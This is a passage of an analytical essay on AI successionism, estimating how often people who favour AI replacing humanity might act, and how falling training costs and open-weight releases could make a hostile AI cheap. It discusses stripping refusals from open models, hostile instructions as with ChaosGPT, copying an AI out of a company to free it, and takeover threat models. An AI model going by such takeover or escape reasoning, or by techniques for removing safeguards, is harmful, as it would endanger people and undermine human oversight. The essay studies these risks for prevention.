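Few studies compare people who turned violent with people who held similar opinions and didn't. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one, in which Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals in Europe and Canada. Both groups distrusted their governments and felt somewhat excluded from society. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have jobs, to have attended university and to have joined political protests. The terrorists had a shallower understanding of Islam, and many had friends who admired violence and pressed them towards it. The samples are small, and the researchers compiled the terrorists' profiles from court records and news reports, but the findings suggest that knowing an ideology well doesn't make people violent.

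### People who want humanity to end

Some people who are not successionists also say that the world would be better without humans. The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End* describes the philosopher David Benatar, a leading defender of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. "Things will someday be the way they should be," he writes, because "there will be no people." The groups and individuals who have tried to act on such wishes range from peaceful to murderous.

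The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, asks people to stop having children so that humanity can die out gradually and the rest of nature can recover. It has no formal membership, so nobody knows how many supporters it has, and it has no known record of violence. Supporters who choose not to have children are acting on the belief. But many other people don't have children either, so it is hard to tell how often the belief is the reason. It is similarly hard to tell a successionist founder from one who only wants to sell more AI.

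Truthdig points out that most philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who favour extinction insist that it be voluntary, whereas successionism is compatible with AIs displacing people against their will. Some successionists, including Sutton, want the change to be voluntary, but the basic view doesn't require it.

In May 2025 a 25-year-old man, Guy Edward Bartkus, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The FBI called it terrorism. Investigators linked him to writings that defended pro-mortalism, the view that it is better to be dead than alive, and that objected to creating people without their consent. The writings also mentioned the recent death of a close friend, so grief may have mattered as much as philosophy. Federal prosecutors charged a second man with supplying materials for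 the bomb, and he died in custody before trial.

Nobody has a reliable count of people with pro-mortalist views, so we can't work out a rate from the Bartkus case. But it does weaken one reason for calm about successionists, which is that sensible people don't try things that won't work. Bartkus bombed a clinic even though one bombing could not end human reproduction, and the clinic's stored embryos survived. Someone who wants to make a statement, or to die, may not care whether the plan could succeed.

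Aum Shinrikyo was an apocalyptic Japanese religious group with a secret weapons programme. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that his followers would survive a coming catastrophic war and that killing people could be good for the victims' souls. The group had about 10,000 followers in Japan, some with scientific training, and money from businesses and donations. In March 1995, when its leaders expected a police raid, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Japanese prosecutors charged about 190 members with crimes, and in 2018 Japan executed 13 of them, including Asahara.

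Those 190 people were about 1.9% of the followers in Japan, roughly 14 times the three-year rate for Americans who call jihad a duty. That figure doesn't measure how many believers chose violence, because most followers knew nothing about the weapons and some of the 190 faced lesser charges. The rate was high because Asahara decided on violence and could assign people with the right skills to it. He also expected his own side to survive, so he was not a successionist or even an extinctionist in the strict sense. Aum is still relevant because educated people with no history of violence did the technical work once a trusted organisation gave it to them.

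### What carries over to successionists

Several differences suggest that successionists would act less often than the people in these comparisons. The largest is that they typically don't call for violence. The American Muslims in the 0.13% calculation had at least agreed that they had a duty, whereas most known successionists say only that replacement is coming, or that it would be good. They also seem to lack the personal grievances and the friends who admire violence that are common in studies of terrorists. No known successionist group has a leader who can order members to build something, as Aum did. Judging from the known cases, successionists are mostly educated people with good jobs, like the non-violent radicals Bartlett and his colleagues studied.

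The difficulty of the task lowers the rate further. Bartkus needed a car, explosives and perhaps one accomplice. Building an AI that could displace humanity would take rare skill, a lot of money and many steps at which a person could lose interest or change their mind. Aum, with thousands of followers and trained scientists, still fell far short of the catastrophe Asahara had predicted.

Other differences would make action more likely. A successionist at an AI company can work on more capable AI without breaking the law or frightening their family. LaPiere's hotel owners readily refused guests in writing but rarely turned away a couple standing in front of them, and someone writing training code never has to face a victim. The work can also look like an ordinary job and pay a good salary, whereas a jihadist risks prison or death. Police work and fear of arrest probably explain some of the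 low rate of jihadist violence, and no one watches successionists in a comparable way.

Very few of the 75,000 people in the jihad calculation would have known how to carry out a large attack, whereas publicly known successionists are disproportionately AI researchers and engineers. Building a dangerous AI may take rare skill, but successionism is unusually common among people who have some of that skill, even if it is rare among them too.

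Because of these differences, the three kinds of conduct that go beyond talk need separate estimates. For (a), building an AI meant to harm or displace people, the violent groups are the closest comparison. A lifetime rate below 1% seems reasonable for successionists who feel a personal duty to act, and a far lower one for those who merely accept replacement. For (c), speeding AI up because one favours replacement, vegetarian professors are a closer comparison, because the action is legal and people can take it a little at a time. Perhaps tens of percent of convinced successionists do it, though many of them would have taken the same jobs anyway.

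Conduct (b), building an AI with its own aims and leaving it uncontrolled, has no close counterpart in these studies. Like not eating meat, it is partly an omission, since the builder leaves out the controls. It doesn't require a wish to hurt anyone, so the moral barrier that keeps most radicals from violence would be weaker. But the builder still needs skill and money, and anyone who has to sell the AI has a reason to keep it obedient. The rate for (b) is therefore probably higher than the rate for (a) and lower than the rate for (c), but these studies don't support a narrower estimate.

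## Why does the view sit alongside ordinary safety work?

The low rates of action among people with comparable beliefs don't explain why successionists in particular hold back. Some of them work at AI companies that employ safety teams, and Faggella, who organises their best-known meetings, also interviews people about how governments could restrain AI. Successionists may hold back simply because hardly anyone could build an AI able to displace humanity today. But there are six other explanations, which predict different behaviour. For example, someone who is waiting for a better AI will stop holding back when it arrives, while someone who only wanted to shock people will have lost interest by then.

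### The successor has to be worthy

Faggella asks for two traits in a worthy successor, consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis. Biologists use that word for the way a living thing keeps producing itself, but he uses it to mean the ability to keep evolving and to generate new experiences.

Most AIs that could kill everyone would probably fail this standard. One that wiped out humanity and had no experiences of its own would end what Faggella most wants to preserve. One that repeated a single pleasant experience forever would be conscious but never develop. So someone who shares his view would defeat their own purpose by building a crude hostile AI.

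Faggella's public work is consistent with this. At a 2025 symposium in San Francisco, he warned that the race to AGI was reckless and that humanity might not be ready for what it was building. Part of his interview with Wright (2026), *AI After Us*, covered succession scenarios to avoid. His podcast series on governing AGI has at least twelve episodes, including *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination*, with the technology critic Aza Raskin. Faggella may not agree with his guests, and an episode title is not enough to infer a detailed position on treaties. But someone who wanted any AI to take over as soon as possible would have little reason to record a dozen interviews about how to govern it.

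But each believer decides what counts as worthy. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and some people set the bar very low. The researcher who told Samuel he was "okay" with extinction thought it was enough that AIs learn from human text, a standard every chatbot on the market would meet. Druggan didn't ask for proof before calling superintelligence "worth the risk". The explanation therefore fits Faggella and people like him well, but fits the rest poorly.

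It also implies that restraint could end abruptly. If a company released an AI that talked movingly about its inner life, some people who had been waiting for a worthy successor would decide that it had come. They would want the AI free of human control, which is conduct (b), even though they would have no better evidence about its consciousness than before.

### It will happen anyway

Someone who is certain that AI will replace humanity has no reason to work towards it, because they expect it to happen anyway. The lab employee who told Teslo that he expected an AI to rule humanity said that we "cannot stop" superintelligence at this point. She thought he sounded resigned, as if somebody else had already settled the question. Teslo also quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that presents replacement as a kind of destiny, in which "man evolved to mine the silicon".

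OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* describes how this might happen without anyone choosing it. The essay is adapted from a Harvard lecture and was published with a note that it gives only the author's views. Its author, the policy writer Dean Ball, opposes handing the future to AIs, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and run the factories, all better than human competitors who also use AI. Once people only slow the business down, its owners have a strong incentive to let the AIs run it. If the same happens across the economy, the market may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's, or more. Ball calls this expectation a silent consensus because people in the industry usually whisper it or leave it unsaid.

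On this account, AI could replace humanity without anyone building a hostile AI. A successionist who believed this could do an ordinary job and rely on competition to bring about the replacement.

But people have often worked for things they believed were inevitable. Many communists thought capitalism was bound to fall, and they organised parties and revolutions to speed it up. Moravec thought the end was near and still offered to help. Sutton says succession is inevitable, yet he gives speeches against limits on AI, which would be pointless if limits could never work. Believing that succession is inevitable may remove the reason for a private project, but it can make ordinary work on AI feel blameless, because somebody else would do it anyway.

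An enforceable agreement to stop building more capable AI would test the explanation, because people who believe replacement is inevitable would have to either give up that belief or fight the agreement. There has been no such test. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the industry slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. But President Trump refused and China called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

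### Conscience and the law

Most people won't kill anyone, whatever conclusion they reach in an argument. When a chain of reasoning ends in something monstrous, they usually suspect a mistake, even if they can't find it. In the same way, a successionist may say that the universe would be better off with AIs in charge and still feel that doing anything to hasten that would be murder.

The way successionists talk supports this. Sutton says we "should not resist" succession, and Druggan wrote that it would be selfish to "prevent" a vastly more valuable AI. Both argue for letting succession happen, and ordinary morality treats letting someone die as less bad than killing them. Moravec's offer of help is an exception, as is Verdon's claim that he is working on bringing consciousness to machines.

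But conscience protects us most against (a), building an AI to harm people, and much less against (b), letting an AI set its own aims and hoping for the best. The law has the same gap. Releasing a weapon to kill people is a crime nearly everywhere, but Bengio had to propose a new offence to cover AIs with their own self-interest. A successionist's conscience may even favour freeing an AI. Sutton, for example, thinks it would be unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves. If many people came to believe that some AIs were conscious, somebody who copied one out of a company's computers might feel they were freeing a prisoner.

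If conscience holds people back, they will still refuse to attack anyone when the tools are cheap, but more of them will want to free AIs as AIs gain moral standing. If only fear of the law holds them back, their behavior will depend on the chance of getting caught. Someone who could act anonymously, or from a country with no relevant rules, would be more likely to try.

### What employers and investors pay for

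Customers buy obedient AI, so companies pay people to build it, and a successionist who needs a salary will help like everyone else. An engineer who tried to act on successionism at work would have to get past code reviews and past colleagues and managers who wanted to ship a product.

People can also act cautiously for commercial reasons without believing in caution. Alberto mentions, but doesn't accept, a cynical reading of Amodei's call for a slowdown as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Musk supported the same call about three weeks before his "biological bootloader" post. We can't infer from his support what he would accept in the distant future, or from the post that he would make xAI careless today.

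This explanation fits employees much better than billionaires and hobbyists, who don't answer to an employer. Page doesn't need a salary, and an independent programmer can do what he likes on his own computer. Investors also pay for speed, which is often at odds with safety.

It also makes the most worrying prediction of the six. Companies now make more money from AI that people can control. In Ball's example, human supervision slows a company down and its rivals overtake it, so companies would make more money by removing the controls. An entire industry could then move towards (b) without any of its engineers changing their minds about whether AI should replace humanity.

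### Cheap talk and belonging

Cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and bind nobody, can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A friend who tells you which restaurant is open has no reason to lie. Cheap talk is much less informative when the speaker benefits from making a claim whether or not it is true.

A statement is more credible when making it has consequences that an insincere speaker wouldn't accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of the 100 people at a San Francisco party are successionists. Saying so at the party has no consequences, so 8 of the 10 do, and 18 of the other 90 say the same to be provocative. Only 8 of the 26 speakers, or 31%, are sincere. Now suppose a newspaper will print the name of anybody who says it. Perhaps 4 of the successionists and 1 of the others still speak up, so 80% of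 the speakers are sincere.

The consequences of stating this view have varied. Druggan lost his job over it, if his account is right. The guests in New York stayed anonymous, presumably because they thought publicity would harm them. Faggella puts his name to the idea every week, but he leads the movement, so it brings him an audience. Sutton's reputation was secure long before he gave the interviews that caused the most alarm, and they have done him little harm.

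The view may even be an advantage among some people in the industry. In the interview that Qureshi summarises, the guest describes "vice signalling", or gaining status by saying things that sound bad. Cheerfully saying that AI should replace us quickly shows that you aren't a "doomer". This works partly because most outsiders find the view repellent, so someone who cared about their opinion wouldn't express it.

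There is decent evidence that not all of this talk is a pose. Critch's colleagues were open with him though he was plainly going to disapprove, so they had little to gain socially. Teslo's conversations in San Francisco convinced her that the people who expect an AI to rule us believe it and aren't just marketing. Moravec and Sutton began saying these things when there was hardly any fashionable crowd to impress. I would guess that posing explains a good share of the jokes and party remarks but very little of what the well-known successionists say.

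If people say AI should replace humanity as a social signal, they should say it less once caution becomes respectable, and they wouldn't act on it however cheap the tools became. Caution may already be gaining respectability. Alberto writes that safety concerns went mainstream in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Nobody seems to have counted successionist remarks before and after, but anyone with access to old posts could.

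### A belief that makes the work bearable

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued in October 2025 that successionism spreads because it relieves distress. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could kill everyone but keep building it, which is distressing because nearly everybody wants to be the hero of their own story. Kulveit adds four more sources of distress: sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side, and the conflict between the risk and the habit of thinking that new technology makes life better.

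A story that removes all of this discomfort at once will appeal to people whether or not it is true. Kulveit thinks culture works like a search process in which people combine old ideas, most combinations go nowhere, and the ones that ease a common discomfort catch on. In this case, some of the old ideas disparage humanity, some raise the moral status of AIs, and some present the replacement of humanity as destiny. Together, they let an engineer believe that the future will be good, that he is on the right side of history, and that his work is helping.

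Kulveit's account explains better than the others why the view coexists so easily with safety work. He lists other beliefs that ease the same discomfort, for example that it is better if the good guys build AGI first, or that one has to be close to the work to make it safer. An engineer needs only one of these beliefs, and someone on a safety team already has a reason to feel good about the job. If Kulveit is right, successionism should therefore be rarer among safety staff than among the people who make models more capable, though no survey has checked this.

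Several readers of Kulveit's essay objected that its explanation is too easy, because any belief could be explained by its emotional appeal. The belief that AI will kill everyone, for example, might appeal to people who like to feel that they possess a terrible secret. If a comforting origin discredits successionism, it also discredits many other beliefs. Other readers doubted that successionists had ever been distressed, since many assume that new technology turns out well. One reader who defended a version of the view said he didn't work in AI, so he had no guilty conscience to soothe.

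Kulveit replied that he had singled out successionism because it needs an unusual explanation. It doesn't help its believers predict or make anything, and hardly any philosophers endorse it. He said questions about what is ultimately valuable are so hard that a clever person can find deep-sounding reasons for almost any answer, and will tend to find them for the answer they already wanted. This argument about likelihood is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A fair test would be to ask people how distressed they are about AI before they encounter the idea, and then see who adopts it.

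If people hold the belief because it eases their distress, they have no plan to carry it out, and cheaper tools won't lead them to make one. We would expect the belief to be most common when AGI is near and in social circles close to its development, and to fade in people who leave the industry. It could still do harm, because an engineer who has stopped feeling uneasy about a reckless project is less likely to object to it.

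### Expecting AI to rule, and working on safety

Handoverists show that a person can accept eventual rule by AI and still work sincerely on safety. The lab employee who told Teslo that he expected humanity to lose control for good added that this was "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die. Someone who thinks human control will end whatever happens can still do safety research to make it more likely that the AI in charge looks after people.

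Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion more hopefully in Astral Codex Ten, where he treats government as a service. If robots collect rubbish better than people, we will let them, and he sees no reason in principle to exempt the president, who is supposed to be a public servant. He also makes a more practical argument for military AIs that are loyal to democracy. Coups usually fail because a would-be tyrant needs workers and soldiers, who may refuse. Once AIs have replaced both, whoever commands the AIs can seize power, and needs to succeed only once. Building in that loyalty would need some of the most reliable alignment research ever done.

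Scott Alexander also wants governments to slow AI down. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi reports that Alexander still supports a worldwide pause in AI development but doubts it will happen. If the race continues, Alexander wants people who take alignment seriously inside the companies, so he opposes telling worried employees to quit. Zvi thinks this is badly wrong and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop. They disagree about tactics, and mainly about whether anyone can align a superintelligence during a race, but neither wants AI to replace people.

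So Alexander can consistently hold that the world should pause, that safety researchers should stay in their jobs, and that people might one day choose to let an aligned AI govern. A pause would give researchers time to do the alignment work that a handover depends on. *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent people in AI safety, combines the same ideas. Teslo says it contains the most concrete account of handover she has found, and Zvi describes its main plans as ways to work for a global pause.

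Handoverists arguably need safety more than anyone, because they may only get to hand over once. Voters can risk a mediocre government if they can remove it, but they may not be able to take power back from an AI. People who look forward to the handover may also be too easily satisfied that the AI is ready, so Teslo's doubt that anyone could ever prove its benevolence is the most serious objection to the idea.

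### Would the same reasoning lead a successionist to do safety work?

The view of someone like Faggella largely fits with ordinary safety work because he needs an AI with particular traits. That requires engineers who can give an AI the traits they intend and tell whether they have succeeded, which is a large part of alignment research. His version may be harder, because he can't use the usual target of an AI that does what people want. He has to say what makes a future valuable when there are no people in it to ask. Simple formulas go wrong quickly. For instance, an AI told to maximise complexity might fill the universe with random noise, which is very complex in one mathematical sense but worthless.

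He would also have reason to be patient. Suppose that a hurried project has a 20% chance of producing a worthy successor, and that a careful one has a 60% chance but takes 25 years longer. If the successor's civilisation might last a billion years, starting 25 years late costs one part in 40 million of its future. Delay matters much more if something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. With a yearly risk *r* of that, the careful project is better as long as

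0.6 × (1 − *r*)²⁵ > 0.2

which holds for any risk below about 4.3% a year. A risk that high would give us a two-in-three chance of disaster within the 25 years. If care raised the chance of success only from 20% to 25%, the threshold would fall to about 0.9% a year.

The successionist reader who replied to Kulveit thought the risk was high. He argued that, with or without AI, people will sooner or later discover technologies that let a few individuals ruin everything. Since a powerful AI might survive what humanity couldn't, he thought building one soon was the best chance that anything intelligent would remain. He favors replacement, as Faggella does, but his more pessimistic forecast gives him a reason to hurry.

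Sutton's position leads away from safety work for another reason: he objects to alignment on principle. No report describes any of the seven best-known successionists doing technical safety research, although Faggella's interviews on governance come fairly close.

A successionist doing safety research would, like their colleagues, try to find out whether an AI is deceiving its makers and oppose a reckless race. They might all write the same code and the same reports for years. But the successionist would have no lasting interest in an off switch, or in making the AI protect people when it has better uses for their land, so they would disagree with their colleagues once an AI met the successionist's standard and did not intend to keep humans around.

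### Three tests

We could learn which explanations are right by watching what successionists do in private, after leaving an employer, and when they could build an AI to replace humanity.

There is some evidence that employers and public opinion hold people back, but nearly all of it is about what people say. Samuel, Teslo, Lanier and Critch all heard the view in private from people who rarely express it publicly under their own names. This suggests that these pressures keep the view quiet, but it doesn't show what anyone builds at home.

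Two cases are relevant to the second explanation, that employers restrain people who hold this view. Sutton carried on with the same kind of research after he left Alphabet. If Alphabet had been restraining him, we might have expected something more extreme, though he has since worked at start-ups, which have their own investors. Druggan insisted after losing his job that he didn't want extinction. He was hardly bolder than before, but he may have been looking for work.

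There is no data to test the third explanation with an AI that could displace humanity, because nobody has been able to build one. No known successionist has tried even a stunt like ChaosGPT, which is what we would expect under most of the explanations.

| Explanation | In private | After leaving an employer | When the means become available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successor must be worthy | Criticises careless projects, as in public | No change | Waits, then wants to free an AI that seems worthy |
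| It will happen anyway | Resigned, and does ordinary work | No change | Does nothing unless someone might really stop AI |
| Conscience and the law | Conscience: avoids harm. Fear of the law: bolder if nobody can tell | No change | Won't attack people but might free an AI. If only the law held them back, may try |
| Employers and investors | Says more than in public | Bolder | Acts if nobody whose money they need objects |
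| Cheap talk or a badge | Drops the subject among people who dislike it | Stops, unless the new circle likes it | Does nothing |
| Relief from distress | Turns to the idea when the work feels troubling | The view fades on leaving AI | Does nothing, but may not object when others act |
| **Is there data?** | **Some, on talk only** | **Two cases, Sutton and Druggan** | **None for a serious AI** |

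## What would change if building such an AI became cheap?

If building a hostile AI became cheap, more successionists could try it, and each would need fewer helpers. Those who lacked only the means could go ahead, but the lower cost wouldn't make any of them more willing. Nobody has built an AI that could displace humanity, so nobody knows what the first one would cost or how soon other people could afford a copy. The best guide is what today's leading systems cost and how quickly the cost of matching them falls.

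### Training a new system

Developers give an AI its abilities in a training run, a long computation that sets the model's parameters. The cost of training a leading model rises about 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. By July 2026, the most expensive run had used hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware and energy, about ten times as much as GPT-4 needed, as Dror Poleg shows in *The price of the frontier*.

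The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A later developer could skip some of these experiments only if the first had published what it learned.

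Building an AI as capable as an older one gets cheaper every year because chips improve and developers find better methods. Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI.

Several of the lower estimates agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three between threefold and fourfold, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets 3.5-fold by a different method, based on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, though a key number in its calculation comes from only two model families.

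The higher estimates come from more recent models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power later developers need to match an earlier result fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This includes improvements that developers make after the main training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and gets estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold and a warning that the method is quite unreliable.

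Somebody building a hostile AI would probably be catching up, so the higher figures look more relevant, but they would probably also have a small budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Better training data may explain most of the gains, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and companies can keep their data private.

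Cheaper chips also lower the cost. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, so if better methods cut the computing power needed threefold in a year, the cost falls about 4.5-fold.

Suppose the first AI able to displace humanity costs $1 billion to train (an invented figure). If the cost of matching it falls by a factor of *f* each year, that cost will reach a lower price *p* after ln($1 billion / *p*) / ln *f* years.

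| Yearly fall in cost | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 5-fold | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 2.8 |

A rich individual or a small company could pay $1 million, and a keen hobbyist could pay $10,000. If the first such AI cost $100 billion, each wait calculated with a fivefold fall in cost would be about three years longer. The cost may also never fall to $10,000, because nobody knows the least computing power that an AI of this kind needs.

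### Altering or instructing an existing one

Someone who wants a hostile AI can start with an existing model, which already has the abilities, and change only its aims. It is already cheap to alter an open-weight model so that it stops refusing, or to give an existing model hostile instructions, as ChaosGPT's maker did.

The waits in the table therefore matter only while every developer keeps its most capable models private. If one company published an AI that could displace humanity, the cost of a hostile version would immediately drop from $1 billion to the cost of altering and running the published AI.

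That might happen soon. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. The average gap in score was 8 points, and the leading models have recently gained 14 points a year. At that pace, 8 points would take about seven months, so the four-month figure may slightly understate how far the open models lag.

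A hostile AI would probably need to break into computers, so its cybersecurity skills may matter more than its score on general tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on these skills. In the institute's earlier tests of open models, the gap was six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated a lag of six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3.

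Running the AI could still be expensive, because displacing humanity would presumably take many copies working at once. But according to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) mentions a study that found the price fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold on another.

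No company has to release an AI that could kill everyone, and most would presumably refuse if they knew what it could do. But they might not know, because people keep finding new uses for a model after its release. Whether hostile AI becomes cheap within months or over several years could therefore depend on one company's decision to release a model, and nobody can predict that decision from cost trends.

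### How many people have to agree

Training a leading AI takes a large staff. If its purpose were to displace humanity, many of them would have to know and go along with it. This makes such a project harder to carry out, but the obstacle would disappear if one person could build the AI alone. Suppose 5% of qualified candidates would knowingly join. If a founder chose five at random and each decided independently, the chance that all five agreed would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

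A real founder would keep asking until five people agreed, which would mean approaching about 100 people and being refused by about 95. The danger is that someone who refuses will report the project. If one in ten refusers would, then for every 100 people asked, 5 join and 9.5 report it, so the chance that someone joins before anyone reports it is 5/14.5, or about 34%. The founder needs this to happen five times in a row, and the chance of that is about 0.5%. If only one in a hundred refusers would report it, the chance of recruiting all five first is about 42%.

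The filter therefore depends heavily on colleagues being willing to speak up and having somebody to tell. A law that protects employees who report such a project would help even if it didn't change anyone's opinion of successionism.

The calculation also assumes recruits would decide independently, and they wouldn't. A founder would start with friends and with people who had already said they agreed, perhaps at an event like Faggella's symposium. Once one respected engineer had joined, others would find it easier to follow. If the first person had a 5% chance of agreeing but each of the next four had a 50% chance, all five would agree about 0.3% of the time, 10,000 times as often as if each had an independent 5% chance. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, who already belonged to the same group, are an extreme case.

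The filter also works only on people who know the project's purpose. Someone who told one trusted partner the truth and lied to everyone else would get past most of it.

Cheap AI reduces the number of people needed to build such a system, because agents can do some of the work. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled roughly every month. People who use agents heavily may need fewer colleagues, although their company can still see what the agents are doing. Someone who ran an altered open-weight model at home would have no colleagues or supplier who could object.

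### A model of attempts

A simple model combines the cost of building with people's willingness to do it. Let *N* be the number of successionists, *c* the share of them who have the means to build a hostile AI, and *a* the chance that one who has the means will try in a given year. The expected number of attempts a year is then

*N* × *a* × *c*

and the chance of at least one attempt within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*N* × *a* × *c* × *t*).

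Every input in this example is invented. No survey has measured *N*, and how often other believers act on their beliefs gives only a loose idea of *a*. Suppose there are 10,000 successionists and *c* is 0.001, so ten of them have the means. If one in 10,000 of those with the means would try each year, we would expect one attempt every thousand years, and the chance of one within ten years is about 1%.

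If building becomes so cheap that half of the successionists have the means, *c* rises to 0.5. We would expect an attempt every two years, and the chance of at least one within ten years is about 99%, even though nobody has become more willing to try. But if only one in a million would try each year, the chance is about 5% even with *c* at 0.5. The table shows the chance of at least one attempt in ten years for 10,000 successionists.

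| Yearly chance that a successionist with the means tries | 0.1% have the means | 5% have the means | 50% have the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% |

The model multiplies its inputs, so a tenfold change in any of them has the same effect, and *a* matters most because we know least about it. The hypothetical poll result of 5% was consistent with true shares of successionists that differed by a factor of about 18. The comparisons for *a* differ by a factor of nearly 300, from about one in 2,300 a year for people who call jihad a duty to less than one in 640,000 for people who share QAnon's central belief. The true rate for successionists could lie outside that range.

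Cheap AI changes one input, *c*, the share of successionists who can afford to build such an AI. In the example, this raises the expected number of attempts 500-fold. But *c* can't exceed 1, so once half of all successionists can afford to build one, further price drops can at most double the expected number of attempts.

The model also assumes that successionists willing to build a hostile AI are no more likely than other successionists to have the skills and money to do it. But someone determined to build one would learn the skills and look for the money, so willing people might be overrepresented among the first who are able to. A lot depends on whether employers, lenders and colleagues would notice them.

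The value of *a* could also change. It could jump in the year a seemingly worthy successor arrived, or fall if people who liked the idea when it was remote decided they didn't want it once it was possible.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a technology that makes mass destruction easy can be dangerous even if hardly anybody wants to use it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology can't be un-invented. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

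His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

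To show how a black ball might work, he imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to keep this secret, but other scientists would rediscover it. Governments could also confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Hundreds of cities might be destroyed, because among billions of people, hundreds would be willing to destroy one.

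Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He lists hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among their motives. However self-defeating an action is, he expects a small fraction of people to choose it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and can't be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide.

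The more damage a technology can do in a single use, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. An AI able to displace humanity would be more like the germ, since one success might be enough.

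He supports this by noting that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. This is good evidence that needing a team doesn't stop everyone, but weaker evidence about people who want humanity to end, because both groups expected their own side to survive.

The claim that somebody will do any given thing is also more convincing for quick acts than for long ones. Out of 8 billion people, somebody will press any button put in front of them. Fewer will work competently towards a catastrophe for a year, and still fewer will do it without telling anyone. So the case for a large residual gets stronger as building a hostile AI gets quicker, and this effect is separate from the rise in *c*.

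Most known successionists don't belong in the residual, since Bostrom defines it by what people would do. But someone could belong in it without hatred or despair. A successionist who released an AI to take over from us might think he was continuing civilisation in a better form.

Persuading half of successionists to change their minds may reduce the danger by much less than half. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. We don't know whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so disaster could take thousands of attackers or just one. That range covers about four factors of ten, and halving the residual is a change of only 0.3 of a factor of ten, or about 7.5% of the range.

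The attempts model leads to a similar conclusion only when attempts are likely. Halving *N* lowers the chance of an attempt to about 92% in the 99% case, and to about 2.5% in the 5% case. Arguing with successionists is therefore much more useful if few of them would ever act.

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on stronger governance. His doubt is reasonable, since people have invented many things without finding a black ball, but until recently very few of those inventions could have let a small group kill everyone, so our survival is weak evidence about inventions that could.

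### The same sum for engineered germs

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, worked out how long a civilisation would last once many people had the power to end it. He was partly trying to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many planets. Let *E* be the number of people or groups who could end civilisation, and *P* the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is then

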